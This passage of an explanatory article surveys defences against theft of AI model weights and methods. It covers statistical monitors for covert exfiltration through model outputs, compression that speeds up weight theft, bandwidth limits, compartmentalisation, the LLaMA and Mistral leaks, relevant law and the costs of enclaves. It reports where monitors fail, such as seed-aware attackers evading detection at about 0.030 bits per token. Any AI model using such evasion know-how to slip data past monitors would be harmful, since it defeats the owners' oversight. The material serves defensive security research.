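A provider still has to decide when small discrepancies together justify an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied the simplest rule to the 2025 method, raising an alarm at the first token that the method put in its most suspicious category. In simulated runs of 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs and missed every run of one type of attack, in which the attacker did not know the seed.

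Their replacement keeps a running score for the server. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the answer deviates in a way honest answers seldom do. On honest traffic the score should not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in measuring normal behaviour, the researchers put the overall chance of a false alarm at no more than 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

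The new monitor caught every attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. When attackers knew the seed, it caught all of them on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits sent per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take over 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400. The monitor is therefore much better at protecting a large set of weights than at protecting the key that decrypts them.

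### Compression by thieves and by providers

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that a thief may be able to compress them first. The thief can compress them more than an ordinary user would, because the compressed copy doesn't have to run quickly and further training can repair the damage.

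Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. The compressed model lost only 1.6% on a broad test of knowledge. If a trillion-parameter model could be compressed as much, it would take up 144 gigabytes, and stealing it at 5 gigabytes a day would take 29 days instead of 200.

The shorter time also makes the thief less likely to be caught. If the owner has a 1% chance of discovering the theft each day, a thief who needs 200 days has a 13% chance of escaping notice, while one who needs 29 days has a 75% chance.

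Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be compressible by a factor of 100 or more. The evidence for this is weaker, because they measured how closely compressed Llama-3-70B weights matched the originals but did not restore a working model from them. When they compressed Qwen2-7B to about 1.5 bits per parameter and repaired it with much less training, it answered 48.5% of the same test's questions correctly. An owner should still base the limit on the compressed size, with a margin for better methods.

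Providers can also compress the text they send, which lets them lower the limit without affecting customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that text is usually easier to compress than weights. According to the post about their work, a language model adapted to the subject compressed chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size. A provider that sends a terabyte of text a day could then set a daily limit of about 100 gigabytes. Stealing a one-terabyte model uncompressed would take at least ten days instead of one, but a thief who compressed the weights to 144 gigabytes would need only about a day and a half.

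A limit on outgoing data gives little protection to small files. The post considers a team of about 20 people who share an open model with a private LoRA adapter and need around 0.7 gigabytes of outgoing data a day. With the limit set at that level, an adapter of 10 to 200 megabytes could be sent out in 20 minutes to seven hours.

### Architecture and methods that people carry

A description of a model's architecture is even smaller. A 200-character summary of its layers and dimensions would take less than four milliseconds to transfer under a limit of 5 gigabytes a day, and an engineer could memorize it. RAND left architecture out of the security levels it published in 2024 partly for this reason, and because many more employees need to know it.

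Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's approach to cover the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, including its architecture. They list 44 ways this knowledge can leak. A company can't lock the knowledge in one enclave because it exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The experts they consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker could readily exploit people and careless procedures. An employee may also accidentally reveal a method in a conference talk or casual conversation.

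The main recommended defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the knowledge needed for the job. An engineer who speeds up one type of layer may not need to know how many layers the model has or how the company trained it. Compartmentalisation reduces what one leak can reveal, but also makes it harder for colleagues to spot each other's mistakes or combine their ideas.

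Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for knowledge of a company's methods, which the company applies in addition to its protections for model weights. The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. The top two may require shielded offices, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its methods, since strict secrecy about methods interferes with far more of its daily work than strict protection of weights does.

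### Recorded leaks, company practice and the law

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA weights in February 2023, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked a version of a Mistral model.

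In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders. This supports RAND's warnings about insiders and extra copies in less secure places. A restricted interface might have prevented both leaks, but a limit on data leaving the developer's servers would have made no difference. Neither case provides much evidence about attacks by states or attacks on inference servers, so the argument for the defences at SL4 and SL5 still rests mainly on expert opinion and comparisons with break-ins at government agencies and other technology companies.

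Companies' statements about their own defences are only a partial check on that opinion. Rinberg writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to prevent theft of its weights. When Anthropic announced stricter security in May 2025, it also mentioned limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person authorisation for access to weights. It said the measures were meant mainly for sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closer to SL3 than to SL5. Outsiders can't verify how well these controls work.

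Current law requires some protection but does not prescribe RAND's levels. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. Both laws leave developers considerable freedom to choose their security measures.

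### What the restrictions cost

Researchers in a Weight Enclave couldn't change a program and immediately run it again, because each version would need testing and a signature. The SL5 draft relaxes this by letting them run less carefully reviewed experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, as long as the experiments don't need direct access to protected weights. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because enclaves can't have a direct network connection to each other and staff would have to carry any transfer above the outgoing limit on encrypted drives. RAND's interviewees differed widely on how costly such measures would be, and those that most affected productivity and collaboration were among the most controversial.

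Outside scrutiny would also become harder. An independent researcher studying the model's internal workings would have to work inside an enclave, with approved code and a constant escort, and send results out through the same limited connection as everything else. At SL4 and above, RAND also expects companies to treat details of their security systems as sensitive, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the protection works.

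A model under the SL5 draft can't serve the public, because its network contains no publicly accessible systems. This is the draft's greatest commercial cost, and Thiergart and colleagues accept it because they have in mind a company whose model is worth more for automating the company's own research than for sale. Few customers could host such a model themselves, because their server rooms would have to meet the same rules on construction and staffing.

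*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which customers use a weaker model that queries a stronger, protected one. In the experiments, the weaker model generated a draft answer and ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the stronger model had to send out only ten bits. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7% to 38% on harder ones. The post about the work says the method is not reliable enough for production, and for now it helps least with the hard problems for which customers would want the stronger model.
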